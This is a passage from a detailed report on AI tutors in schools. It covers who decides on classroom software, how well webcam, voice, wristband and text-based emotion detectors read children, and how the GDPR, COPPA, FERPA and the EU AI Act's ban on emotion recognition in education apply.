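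Parents had little say in any of this. In August, a mother in an affected district who didn't want her son to use Gemini in Classroom had to hope that an administrator would turn it off. In September, a mother in Los Angeles couldn't keep an approved chatbot on her daughter's school laptop, even though her daughter had been using it well. New York gives families a say through parent councils and a new advisory coalition. It also promises to send guidance to families whose children's classes join a trial, but its policy page doesn't mention asking each family for permission.

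### Whether schools decide well

The best practical argument for letting schools decide is that asking parents about every tool would take a lot of work. At the American average of 48 edtech tools per pupil, a class of 25 would require 1,200 separate decisions. The evidence on privacy notices suggests that parents would make most of those decisions by signing a form they hadn't read.

Schools can also know more than parents about a tool. In New York, every tool must pass a central privacy and security review before pupils can use it, and state law requires each vendor to sign an agreement on how it will handle pupils' data. A teacher can see whether the tutor is helping, which a parent could not learn from a privacy notice.

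A single decision for the whole class is also fairer in one respect. If each child needed a signed form, some would miss out because a parent worked nights, didn't read English well or never saw the form. Those children may need the extra practice most. The teacher would also have to plan two versions of the lesson.

But schools can't examine everything either. If a district that used 2,982 tools spent half a working day on each, the review would take about 12,000 hours, or six people's work for a year. Many districts have nobody to spare for this. Even New York's review currently covers only privacy and security. The city says it is still building the capacity to check tools for bias and whether they improve learning. Without knowing whether a tool works, a school can't judge whether its benefits justify the data it collects.

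Bargaining power varies even more. A teacher who signs up for a free app has no more influence over its terms than a parent would. New York forbids its schools to accept free software that would otherwise cost money. Schools do better when they negotiate together. In the Netherlands, the organisations that buy technology for schools and universities commissioned a study of privacy risks in Google's education software, and the Dutch regulator advised schools to stop using it unless Google fixed the problems. In 2021 Google agreed to tighter limits on how it used the data. No parent could have obtained those terms alone, and few adults get anything like them for the software they use at home. Yet New York and Los Angeles, despite their size, have so far not obtained a version of Google Search without AI, so even a very large customer may need a regulator's support.

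A school's interests also differ from a child's. The Skellefteå board reasonably wanted to save teachers' time, but its plan required pupils to give up pictures of their faces. Parents who dislike such an arrangement can complain or vote for a different school board, but their children may have left the school before anything changes.

School decisions can protect pupils better than individual consent, but only if someone competent has checked the product and can reject it. If a teacher just clicks "accept", or a vendor changes a default setting over the summer, the pupil has less protection than an adult who can close her own account. The law should hold the school responsible for its own choice instead of treating that choice as the parents' consent.

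The school should decide whether the class uses the fractions tutor and what it needs to record, since the lesson won't work if each family sets different terms. But a family should be able to refuse optional features such as the webcam without giving a reason, and the girl should then get the same lesson with the camera off. This adds almost no work for the teacher if the school has bought a tutor that works without the camera.

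## How emotion sensing works and how well it reads children

A family deciding whether to refuse the webcam needs to know how well emotion sensing works. The camera records signs such as a lowered brow or a turned head, and software uses them to estimate how likely it is that the pupil is bored, because no sensor can record boredom directly. This estimate is inferred data, like the 0.79 for fractions, but it is much harder to check. The tutor can compare its estimate of the pupil's maths with her next answer, but nothing she does later shows for certain whether she was bored.

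### From the webcam to the next exercise

In *Using Video to Automatically Detect Learner Affect in Computer-Enabled Classrooms*, Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues (2016) built and tested emotion detectors in the computer lab of an American public school. The 137 pupils, most of them 13 to 15, played a physics game, about 20 at a time. They fidgeted, talked and crowded round each other's screens.

A cheap webcam on each monitor filmed the pupil. Software then turned the video into features, which are numbers that a program can compare. It estimated the probability that the face was making each of 19 movements, such as lowering the brow or raising the corners of the lips, and measured the position of the head and how much the body moved.

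Meanwhile, trained observers in the room glanced sideways at one pupil after another and noted whether each seemed engaged, frustrated, bored, delighted or confused. These notes were the labels, the answers the program had to reproduce. The researchers gave the features and labels for two-thirds of the pupils to a classifier, a program that finds which patterns of features tend to go with which label, and tested it on the remaining pupils.

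In a finished product, the tutor would respond to the classifier's output by choosing an easier exercise, offering a hint or alerting the teacher.

Mistakes can enter at every stage. In about a third of the observations, the software couldn't find a usable face because the pupil had moved quickly, sat in bad light or put a hand over her face. The classifier also learns the observers' mistakes, so if they label quiet concentration as boredom, it will too.

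### What each signal can show

A webcam records movements of the face, head and body. Gaze tracking uses images of the eyes to estimate where on the screen a student is looking. It can show that she looked at a diagram for ten seconds, but not whether she was thinking about it.

Voice analysis measures pitch, loudness, speed and pauses. It can detect hesitation in a spoken answer, but it cannot assess a silent pupil. In a classroom, the software must also identify who is talking. *Multimodal Speaker Identification in Classroom Environments* (Chrzan, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,801 utterances from eight maths classrooms. Software that used only the sound identified the speaker 39% of the time. Adding information from the transcript raised the figure for students to 50%, so a system that scored frustration from these recordings would often have assigned the score to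 the wrong child. Giving each pupil a headset would largely solve this problem.

A wristband can measure pulse and skin conductance, which rises as the sweat glands become more active. Both mainly show the body's level of arousal. They do not reliably distinguish excitement about a right answer from panic about a test, and a pupil who has just run to class will also have a fast pulse. Bosch and colleagues also cite research in which body signals for the same emotion were more alike within a day than across days, so a detector calibrated one day may be less accurate the next.

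Brainwave headbands, which some Chinese schools have tried, pick up tiny voltages through electrodes on the forehead. The software typically calculates an attention score by comparing slower and faster brainwaves. Blinking, frowning or clenching the jaw also produces voltages, often larger than those from the brain. Even without this interference, the signal can't show what a pupil is concentrating on, which may be a daydream rather than the lesson.

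Keystrokes and clicks need no extra sensor because the tutor already logs them. Rapid guessing, long pauses and repeated requests for hints can all suggest an emotion, but a pupil may also pause because she dropped her pencil. Click patterns can also differ between schools. Bosch and colleagues describe a study by Ocumpaugh and colleagues, who built detectors from the logs of urban, suburban and rural pupils. They scored the detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random moment with the emotion than to a random moment without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Detectors trained on all three groups averaged 0.65, but those trained on one group and tested on another averaged only 0.52.

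In a chat with a language model, a child can write "I'm lost". Text is often the clearest of these signals, but it covers only what she chooses to write, and a word like "fine" is ambiguous. Text is also the easiest signal for a company to use unnoticed. The model already processes her message to answer it, so the company can have it label her mood by adding a line to its instructions, with no camera light to alert her.

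Combining signals helps when one of them is missing. In the physics game, detectors that used both faces and clicks could produce an estimate for 98% of observations, compared with 65% for faces alone. McStay's *Automated empathy in education* describes Intel research that similarly combines data from the camera, the keyboard and mouse, and the time a student takes to act.

### Where the labels come from

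Asking pupils how they feel is the most obvious way to label their emotions, but their answers can be unreliable or incomplete. Wang, Yang and Chen (2025) note in *Using Vision Language Models to Detect Students' Academic Emotion through Facial Expressions* that students sometimes hide their feelings because they fear criticism from teachers or parents. Young children may also struggle to name what they feel. Asking every thirty seconds would disrupt the lesson, while asking only at the end would miss most of the changes.

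Trained observers don't interrupt students, but they have to guess what students feel. Researchers measure observers' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Observers using the method in Bosch and colleagues' study normally have to reach 0.6 before they collect data. Agreement was much lower when Arthur Graesser and colleagues had 28 American college students use a tutoring program called AutoTutor and then label their own emotions from recordings. Two trained judges agreed at 0.36, and the students and their peers at only 0.08. If people disagree this much, a detector's accuracy depends heavily on whose labels the researchers use.

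Actors provide cleaner labels, since everyone knows which emotion they were asked to show, but acted emotions can look quite different from real ones. Bosch and colleagues report an experiment by Hoque and colleagues in which people smiled in only 10% of acted expressions of frustration but in 90% of natural ones. A classifier trained on the acted faces would probably mistake many frustrated pupils for happy ones. Skilled actors don't fully solve the problem. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* found even moderately consistent and distinctive faces for only three of 13 emotion categories (fear, happiness and surprise).

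### The dispute over what faces reveal

Emotion recognition from video assumes that feelings produce recognisable facial movements. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It examined, for example, whether angry people usually scowl and whether people who scowl are usually angry. The second question matters for a detector because it has to infer the feeling from the face.

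The 2019 review "Emotional Expressions Reconsidered" concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough for anyone to identify an emotion from a face. In an analysis of 47 studies that the review cites, the expected expression appeared in about 19% of emotional events on average. Many studies didn't report how often the same expression appeared without the emotion.

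The findings for children were similar. In a study that filmed families at home, children scowled in about 16% of the situations that researchers classed as involving anger, and raised their voices in 42%. When a masked stranger approached one-year-olds, 13% made the face that supposedly shows fear and 37% made the one for joy.

In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 between an emotion and its full predicted expression, or 0.23 when they included partial expressions. The correlation between the strength of the feeling and the strength of the expression was 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions they studied do not reliably occur with their predicted facial expressions.

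A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. It points out that the association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and argues that including more studies, such as those of amusement, would have made the association larger.

Both sides can be right about the numbers because they set different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that facial expressions and feelings are connected. But it also means that the strength of the expression accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the reported feeling, which is far too little for a teacher to judge what one pupil feels.

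Larger studies have since looked beyond the six emotions. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 webcam recordings of adults reacting to short videos. When they averaged many people's reactions to the same video, facial expressions predicted reported feelings well, with correlations of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Predictions from individual reactions were only modestly accurate, even though the researchers had told participants to use their faces expressively. Several of the researchers work at Hume AI, which sells emotion-measuring software. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* reports that 28 kinds of expression kept 63% of their meaning across six countries. That study asked people what expressions they had mimicked meant to them, so it did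 not test whether a face reveals a feeling.

The theoretical dispute continues. In *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) respond to an attempt to reconcile the rival theories. For a tutor, the difference between averages and individuals matters more than this dispute. If thirty pupils frown at the same exercise, the exercise is probably confusing, but one girl's frown is much weaker evidence that she is confused.

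Most of this research also concerns emotions that are rare in lessons. Pupils are more often engaged, bored, confused or frustrated, and Bosch and colleagues call it an open question whether these states have characteristic expressions.

### Accuracy with learners

The video detectors in the physics study did better than chance for every emotion, but only delight stood out:

| Emotion | Share of observations | AUC (0.5 is chance) |
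|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 77.6% | 0.68 |
| Frustration | 13.5% | 0.63 |
| Boredom | 4.3% | 0.61 |
| Confusion | 2.3% | 0.65 |
| Delight | 2.3% | 0.87 |

Delight probably scored highest because it tends to show openly on the face. Boredom and confusion, which a tutor has more reason to detect, were much harder to recognize. But the detectors lost less than 2% of their accuracy on other days and at other times of day.

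Instead of training a special classifier, companies can now show a picture to a general model that handles images and text and ask how engaged the student looks. *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (Goyal, Shah and Rao, 2026) tested five models this way on 300 webcam clips of individual students, using one frame from each clip. The best result was 39% accuracy across four levels of engagement, while always choosing the most common level would have scored 35%. Its kappa, a measure of agreement with the human labels, was about 0.10.

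Rewording the question raised one model's accuracy from 5% to 39% on the same pictures. OpenAI's GPT-4o declined to answer in 98% of cases when the question included an instruction to describe the student's face first.

Two of the models did much better with photographs of whole classes, reaching a kappa of about 0.6. But Goyal and colleagues based the labels for these photographs on visible behaviour, such as raising a hand or using a phone, so a model could match them without detecting what pupils felt.

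Wang and colleagues tested two small open models on 5,000 pictures of students watching lessons online, with equal numbers of confused, distracted, happy, neutral and tired faces. The models scored 51% and 55%, compared with 20% for guessing. Both recognised happy students well but found only 1% or 2% of the distracted ones. The better model did fairly well on confusion, while the other did badly.

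Even a pupil's actions can be difficult for video models to identify. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that the best of several models, without training on classroom examples, identified the action correctly in 52.1% of 46 test cases. Without that training, the models missed subtle differences, such as whether a pupil was reading or writing.

The models in these studies are well behind the best ones available in December 2026, so newer systems may do better, particularly with full video and sound. They would still have to match labels that people often disagree about.

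### Age, skin colour and disability

Developers train most facial emotion models on adults. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (Hallmen, Kampa and André, 2026) tested five such models on children. On posed studio photographs, the models identified 66% to 96% of expressions correctly. On a more varied set of photographs of children aged 2 to 8, they scored 49% to 64%. Untrained adults average 66% on that set, so the pictures are hard for people too. On spontaneous video, the models performed close to chance. In one collection, always answering "happy" would have scored 34%, and the models scored between 30% and 42%.

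Differences in how people took the pictures explain part of this drop, so it doesn't measure the effect of age alone. All five models also tended to label open-mouthed faces as surprised. Accuracy was 46% for open-mouthed faces and 69% for closed-mouthed ones, and a gap of 10 to 21 percentage points remained after the researchers adjusted for the mix of expressions. This error matters for lessons because a pupil who reads aloud or talks to a voice tutor has her mouth open much of the time.

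Hallmen and colleagues also improved the models by retraining only the last layer of each. Pictures of about 25 children, roughly eight per child, were enough for most of the improvement. But the gains mostly didn't carry over to other collections of children's faces, so a vendor would need labelled pictures of children from the place where it planned to use the system.

The evidence on skin colour is mixed. The five models scored 60% with Black children and 61% with White children, but 53% with South Asian children. That last figure comes from only ten children, and the researchers used racial categories instead of measuring skin tone. McStay cites a 2018 study by Lauren Rhue in which commercial systems from Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ gave Black people more negative labels, notably anger, especially when the expression was ambiguous. *FaceXBench* (2025), a test of general models,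 also suggests bias by age, gender and race, though GPT-4o lost marks partly because it declined to answer. Equal accuracy across groups in one test therefore doesn't guarantee equal accuracy in another product, and a false label of anger could harm a pupil more than a false label of surprise.

Disability can make movement a poor guide to feeling in other ways. Barrett and colleagues note that people born blind often move their heads in unusual ways to hear better. A system that treats a turned head as inattention would wrongly mark down a blind pupil who is turning her head to listen. A pupil with facial paralysis may show little expression whatever she feels, and one with a tremor may type unevenly even when she is calm.

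Autistic pupils face a similar risk. Trevisan, Hoskyn and Birmingham combined the results of 37 studies in 2018 and found that autistic people made facial expressions less often and for less time than others did. Some autistic pupils also listen better when they look away. A detector trained mostly on other children could repeatedly record them as bored or distracted. Bosch and colleagues compared results by gender and perceived ethnicity, and Hallmen and colleagues by age, gender and race, but neither group reported results by disability. A school that wants to know how accurately a detector reads its autistic pupils would have to ask the vendor for a separate test.

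### Thirty pupils and 810 alerts

Even a detector that sounds fairly accurate can produce mostly false alerts when the emotion is rare. Suppose a tutor scores each of 30 pupils for confusion every thirty seconds during an hour's lesson. That makes 120 scores per pupil and 3,600 in all. Suppose also that pupils are really confused in 5% of these moments, or 180, and that the detector catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the rest:

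- Correct alerts: 70% of 180 = 126
- Missed moments of confusion: 180 − 126 = 54
- False alerts: 20% of 3,420 = 684
- Share of alerts that are correct: 126 / (126 + 684) = about 16%

The teacher would receive 810 alerts, more than 13 a minute, and about five out of six would be wrong. This hypothetical detector, with an AUC of at least 0.75, is better than the one for confusion in the physics game. Confusion was also rarer in that classroom, occurring in 2.3% of moments. At that rate, only about 8% of the hypothetical detector's alerts would be correct.

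Reducing false alerts helps more than catching every confused pupil. If the detector still caught 70% of moments of confusion but wrongly flagged only 5% of other moments, 42% of its alerts would be correct. If it wrongly flagged only 1%, 79% of its alerts would be correct.

The harm from a false alert depends on what the tutor does with it. If the tutor offers an unnecessary hint, the pupil loses a few seconds. If it adds the alert to a report, the average pupil in this class collects about 23 false entries in one lesson. A girl who always frowns when she concentrates could collect far more. Averaging her scores over a term wouldn't correct this, because the detector would make the same mistake each time.

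### What better accuracy would change

A much more accurate detector would answer the objection that schools are judging children on bad guesses, but it would strengthen the privacy objection because it would reveal more. If a pupil had a miserable morning and chose not to mention it, her teacher, and perhaps the company, could still find out.

McStay warns that attacking these systems only as pseudoscience invites companies to collect more data. To interpret a frown better, they could add information about the child's history, local customs, who else is in the room and what is happening there. The remedy that Hallmen and colleagues found is more modest, but it also requires labelled photographs of more children. Some improvements need no extra data, because a better program can draw more from the same video, but its output would still expose more of the child's inner life.

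More accurate software would also make its labels harder to dispute. An adult can reject a device's reading of her mood or switch the device off, but an industry expert interviewed by McStay and Rosner doubted that children could do the same. A child who says "I wasn't angry" may find it even harder to persuade her teacher if the software is usually right.

Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, showed 132 Australian university students videos of imagined systems that tracked either gaze or facial emotion. The students disliked both kinds of monitoring and ranked autonomy and privacy as their top ethical concerns, ahead of accuracy. Schoolchildren might answer differently.

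Han and colleagues recommend letting students request help themselves. In a fractions tutor, this could be a button marked "I'm stuck". It would miss students who are too shy to press it or don't realise they are confused, but it would need no camera, and students would decide when to tell the tutor how they were doing.

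## Whether the law treats a child's emotions as sensitive data

If an AI tutor estimates a pupil's mood from a webcam, the pupil's protection depends partly on how the law classifies the result. Article 9 of the GDPR bars the use of special category data unless a listed exception applies. The special categories cover ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, some biometric data, health, sex life and sexual orientation. Emotions aren't included, so a boredom score gets the stricter protection only if it counts as health data or as the kind of biometric data Article 9 covers.

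If data about a child's emotions counts as special category data, a state school needs one of the exceptions for such data as well as its public task as a legal basis. The most obvious exception, explicit consent, failed in Skellefteå.

### Four definitions of biometric data

The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and can "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. Article 9 protects biometric data only when a controller uses it to identify someone uniquely.

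Suppose the fractions tutor measures how far the girl lowers her brow and how much she moves, turns this into a boredom score and deletes the video. Those measurements probably couldn't distinguish her from her classmates, and nobody needs them to, because her login already identifies her. The score is still personal data, but it isn't special category biometric data.

The two American definitions of biometric data, in COPPA and FERPA, depend only on whether the data could identify someone. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission expanded COPPA's definition of personal information to include biometric identifiers that can be used for the "automated or semi-automated recognition of ...". Its examples include fingerprints, voiceprints, gait patterns and facial templates. FERPA's regulations define a "biometric record" as a record of measurable biological or behavioural characteristics, such as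 facial characteristics and handwriting, that can be used for automated recognition. A stored voiceprint would therefore qualify under both laws even if nobody had ever matched it to a person.

Data that qualifies gets less protection than it would in Europe, though, because neither COPPA nor FERPA has a stricter tier for sensitive data. COPPA treats a faceprint as personal information, like a home address, and a company generally needs the same parental consent for both. Under FERPA, a biometric record is one of several details that make a school record identifiable.

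The fourth definition comes from the EU's AI Act of 2024. It repeats most of the GDPR's wording but leaves out the part about identification, so the girl's brow measurements count as biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* note the difference and keep the GDPR's definition for data protection questions.

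*Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the American think tank Future of Privacy Forum, objects that under a recital of the AI Act, the Act's definition of biometric data should be interpreted in light of the GDPR's. If a court imported the GDPR's identification test, most emotion detectors would fall outside the Act's rules on emotion recognition, because they don't need to identify anyone. The Commission's reading fits the text better, since legislators knew the GDPR's phrase and omitted it, but no court has settled the matter.

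A Hungarian case from 2022 shows how a regulator can handle emotion data under the GDPR alone. Budapest Bank used software to analyse emotions in recorded phone calls, which captured both customers and employees. The regulator fined the bank 250 million forints (roughly €650,000) and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the regulator treated the voice data as ordinary personal data that carried a high risk, and stressed that employees were in a weak position to object. Ordinary data therefore still has some protection, but the regulator had to weigh the bank's interests against those of the people on the phone, whereas special category status would have required the bank to find an exception.

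### When an emotion score becomes health data

The GDPR defines health data as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveals information about their health status. This definition covers a label such as "signs of depression" but not a boredom score from one lesson on fractions.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the special categories broadly. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation, even though nobody had stated it. In 2023, in a case about Meta, it held that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for anything sensitive. In 2024 it held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even when no prescription is needed and the customer may be buying for someone else.

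These rulings matter for emotion sensing because its output is inherently uncertain. A company can't avoid Article 9 by pointing out that its depression flag is often wrong, or by calling the flag "low engagement" if a teacher would read the pattern behind it as a sign of illness.

The hard cases involve data that shows more than a passing mood but less than a diagnosis. Suppose the girl's chat messages show distress on 15 evenings in a month, and the tutor sends the school counsellor a chart. The chart is probably health data even if it never uses the word "anxiety", because the counsellor receives it as a possible sign of a mental health problem. The argument is much weaker if the tutor uses the same messages only to shorten that evening's exercise and keeps no score. No Court of Justice ruling has dealt with emotion scores, so a school that plans to keep them for months would be wise to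 assume that Article 9 applies.

Attempts to make an emotion detector fairer can also bring in health data. A school might record in the AI tutor that a pupil is autistic, so that the detector doesn't score him as bored when he looks away to listen. That record is health data, even if his boredom score is ordinary data.

### What the EU has banned in schools

The AI Act deals with emotion recognition in schools directly. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has prohibited a practice that meets four conditions:

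- someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it
- the system infers a person's emotions
- this happens in the area of the workplace or education institutions
- the system isn't intended for medical or safety reasons

The ban applies to both the company that supplies the system and the school that uses it. Consent doesn't lift the ban, even if every parent in the class signs a form.

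The Act's reasons are in Recital 44, which cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person doesn't always express them the same way. The recital also says the systems can discriminate and intrude on people's rights, particularly where one side has power over the other, as a school does over its pupils.

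A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives these figures for a newer ban on sexual deepfakes, but they apply to every practice that Article 5 prohibits. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would face a fine of at most €140,000. Each country decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so a state school may face no fine.

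The AI Act doesn't apply in England, so it doesn't protect the girl in the English school. If she moved to a school in Dublin, the Act would prohibit the school from using a webcam to detect whether she was bored.

### Borderline cases in the Commission's guidelines

The Commission published its guidelines on the bans in February 2025. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's telecoms regulator, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines aren't binding and that the Court of Justice has final authority on interpretation. But they are the most detailed account of how regulators are likely to read the ban.

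The Act lists 11 emotions as examples, and boredom isn't among them. But the European Commission treats the list as open, and counts both measuring employees' boredom and inferring students' interest and attention as prohibited. A company can't avoid the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. The ban doesn't cover physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a vendor might claim that its webcam detects tired pupils, though a drooping head could mean either tiredness or boredom. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that nobody has said whether a mood counts as an emotion.

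Software infers an emotion when it concludes that a pupil is happy, but not when it only records that she is smiling. A school could in theory count smiles as long as nobody used the count to work out how pupils felt, but it is hard to think of another reason for a maths tutor to count them.

The Commission reads the ban as limited to inferences from biometric data, although the article refers only to "AI systems to infer emotions of a natural person". It counts faces, voices, posture, heartbeats, brainwaves and the way someone types as biometric, but not written words. Under this reading, a school can't use a tutor that infers a girl is frustrated from how hard and fast she hits the keys, but it can use one that infers this because she typed "this is so stupid".

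Many AI tutors rely on signals that fit neither example. A pupil who opens four hints in a minute is making choices, which are not obviously a "behavioural characteristic" in the way her typing rhythm is. The Commission describes behavioural biometrics in terms of movements, gestures and motor skills, which suggests that the ban covers keystroke timing but not hint requests.

The law is even harder to apply to voice tutors, because it prohibits inferring sadness from a trembling voice but not from a transcript of the same sentence. A model that processes sound directly may not separate the tone from the words, so even its developer may be unable to tell which one it used.

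During an online exam, a university may track where a student is looking to check for forbidden notes, because this doesn't involve emotions. It is not allowed to use the same camera to detect anxiety. The law is less clear on software that claims to detect an intention to cheat. The Act's general definition of emotion recognition covers "emotions or intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks intentions may be excluded, while the Commission and the Dutch data protection authority include them. In *Teaching without emotions*, Kupiec, a Polish data protection lawyer and researcher, also argues for including them when the software draws on biometric clues such as eye movements. Kupiec expects that exam monitoring would otherwise pass as harmless "behavioural analytics".

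Whether the ban applies depends less on where a pupil uses the software than on who told her to use it. A language app that detects its users' emotions is allowed if she chooses it for herself at home. If her school requires the same app, the ban applies, presumably even when she uses it at home for homework. The Commission doesn't discuss apps that a teacher merely recommends. If most of the class follows the recommendation and later lessons build on it, it ought to count as a requirement.

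An AI tutor that reports only a class average probably still counts as inferring individual children's emotions. To calculate that "60% of the class is confused" from 30 webcams, it first makes an inference about each child. By contrast, the Commission accepts that a system measuring the general noise and mood of a crowd doesn't infer any particular person's emotions.

### Four items compared

The table below compares four kinds of data that a school's AI tutor might hold about a pupil, assuming that the data is linked to her account and that each law applies. For the AI Act, this means that the school is in the EU.

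| Item | GDPR | COPPA | FERPA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face template for login | Special category biometric data | Personal information, as a biometric identifier | Biometric record | Not emotion recognition, so outside the ban |
| Boredom score from a webcam | Ordinary personal data, unless it reveals something about health | The video is personal information; the score probably is too, once combined with her account | Not a biometric record, but protected if part of her education record | Banned |
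| Frustration score from typing | Ordinary personal data, unless it reveals something about health | Typing patterns may be a biometric identifier; the score is treated like the boredom score | The patterns may be a biometric record; the score is protected if part of her education record | Banned |
| Distress inferred from chat text | Health data if it reveals something about mental health, otherwise ordinary | The messages are personal information; the inference probably is too | Not a biometric record, but protected if part of her education record | Outside the ban |

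The COPPA entries are marked "probably" because the statute covers information that a company collects from a child, and a company produces a score itself. For this reason, the Federal Trade Commission declined in 2024 to propose inferred data as a separate category. It added that an inference could still be covered if a company combined it with other personal information, as a tutor does when it stores a score in a named account.

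Only the face template counts as biometric data under all three data protection laws, yet it arguably reveals the least about the girl. It shows who she is, which the school already knows. The inference about distress could reveal something she has told nobody, and it is the only one of the three emotion items that an EU school may use for ordinary teaching. European law protects the inference well if it counts as health data, but a company will usually make that decision first.

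### Emotion recognition outside the ban

If a family in France buys a tutor that uses a webcam to detect boredom and uses it at home, the ban doesn't apply, but the AI Act classes most permitted emotion recognition as high-risk. The maker will have to manage risks, check the quality of its training data, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems also include smartwatches that detect feelings from heart rate, according to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*. Face login generally isn't classed as high-risk because the person knowingly takes part, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains.

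These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The amendments did not change the ban on emotion recognition in schools.

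Since August 2026, as originally scheduled, an organisation that uses an emotion recognition system has had to tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating. The law firm COBALT stresses that the postponement doesn't affect the Act's transparency rules. For the next year, the AI Act entitles the French family to know that the webcam is estimating boredom, but not to a product that meets the high-risk standards. The GDPR applies throughout that period.

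A tutor that infers feelings only from text isn't an emotion recognition system under the Act, so neither the ban nor this notice duty applies to it. It may still be high-risk, because the Act separately lists AI that evaluates learning outcomes in educational institutions, including when the results steer a pupil's learning. A school tutor that chooses exercises based on what a pupil has mastered seems to fit that category, whether or not it infers her mood. The duties for high-risk systems in this category also start in December 2027.

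### Enforcement and proposed changes

By early December 2026, no authority was publicly known to have fined a school or company for breaking the emotion recognition ban. Schools may be obeying the ban, since it makes webcam software that detects boredom hard to sell. It's also possible that nobody is checking, because some countries were slow to set up the authorities responsible. Anyone can complain to these authorities, but parents first have to know that the software infers emotions.

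In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR through a package known as the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have limited the special categories to data that directly reveals a sensitive trait, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* reports that the official version dropped the idea. Anu Talus, who chairs the board of EU data protection authorities, said she was "quite relieved", according to Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*. The change would have removed much of the protection the Court of Justice had established for pupils. A month of distress scores might have become ordinary data, because it suggests a mental health problem but does not directly reveal one.

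The Commission also wanted the definition of personal data to depend on whether the organisation holding the data could identify the person. A company that received boredom scores labelled with code numbers could then have argued more easily that it wasn't holding personal data. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that EU governments rejected the new definition when they agreed their position in October 2026. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

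The Commission also proposed two new exceptions to Article 9, according to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update*. One would allow biometric verification when the data and the means of checking it stay under the person's sole control. A pupil could then unlock an AI tutor with her face if the template never left her own tablet. The other would let AI developers process sensitive data they encounter incidentally in training, provided they take strong precautions. Pupils' chats could easily contain such data.

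None of these proposals would add emotions to the special categories. The United Kingdom could do so more quickly, because a 2025 Act lets ministers add new kinds of data by regulation.

### Whether the ban goes too far or not far enough

The best argument for the ban is that it protects children even if they understand nothing about it. Nobody has to read a notice, judge a vendor's accuracy figures or refuse a teacher. This is a large advantage because consent works so badly at school.

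Some critics think the ban depends too much on the poor science behind emotion detectors, and would lose its justification if the detectors improved. Kupiec replies that its main basis is the school's power over its pupils, which better software would only increase. This argument is persuasive for a score that reaches a teacher or a report, but less so for software that makes an exercise easier without storing the reason, since the school gains no power from an inference it never sees. For that use, the case for the ban relies more on the detectors' unreliability and on the need for a rule that inspectors can enforce. A school can't easily prove to a parent that a camera's output is used only for the next exercise.

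Disabled pupils could lose useful support. A boy who doesn't speak may be unable to tell his teacher that he is close to panic, and a wristband that detected this might spare him distress. The European Commission allows emotion recognition that assists autistic students or improves accessibility for blind or deaf students, and mentions systems that help a pupil understand other people's feelings. But it interprets the medical exception narrowly. Therapeutic products must be certified medical devices. General monitoring of stress or wellbeing doesn't qualify, nor does a system meant to detect depression among students. The school must show that nothing less intrusive would work, and can't use the data for anything else.

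The safety exception is equally narrow, covering threats to life and health but not to property. The Commission gives the example of a worker whose stress or poor concentration could be dangerous around machinery or chemicals. A vocational school might make the same case for a pupil using a lathe, but not for a pupil doing ordinary desk work.

So the ban probably blocks some support for disabled pupils, but not all. Certification takes money and time, and a company with a few hundred potential users may not bother. But a general exception for "support" would be a mistake, because a vendor could describe almost any classroom detector that way. Detectors may also be least reliable for the pupils the exception would serve. It would be better to help makers of genuine assistive devices pay for certification, and to let schools try simpler aids first, such as a card the boy can turn over when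 he needs to leave the room.

Kupiec identifies a further obstacle even for exempt systems. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate enough for its purpose, and nobody can check an inferred feeling against the real one. Kupiec concludes that compliance would be very hard to defend. This conclusion is a little too strong, because an entry such as "the wristband detected rising arousal at 10:40" can be accurate and may be all a teaching assistant needs. It is much harder to justify recording "he was angry".

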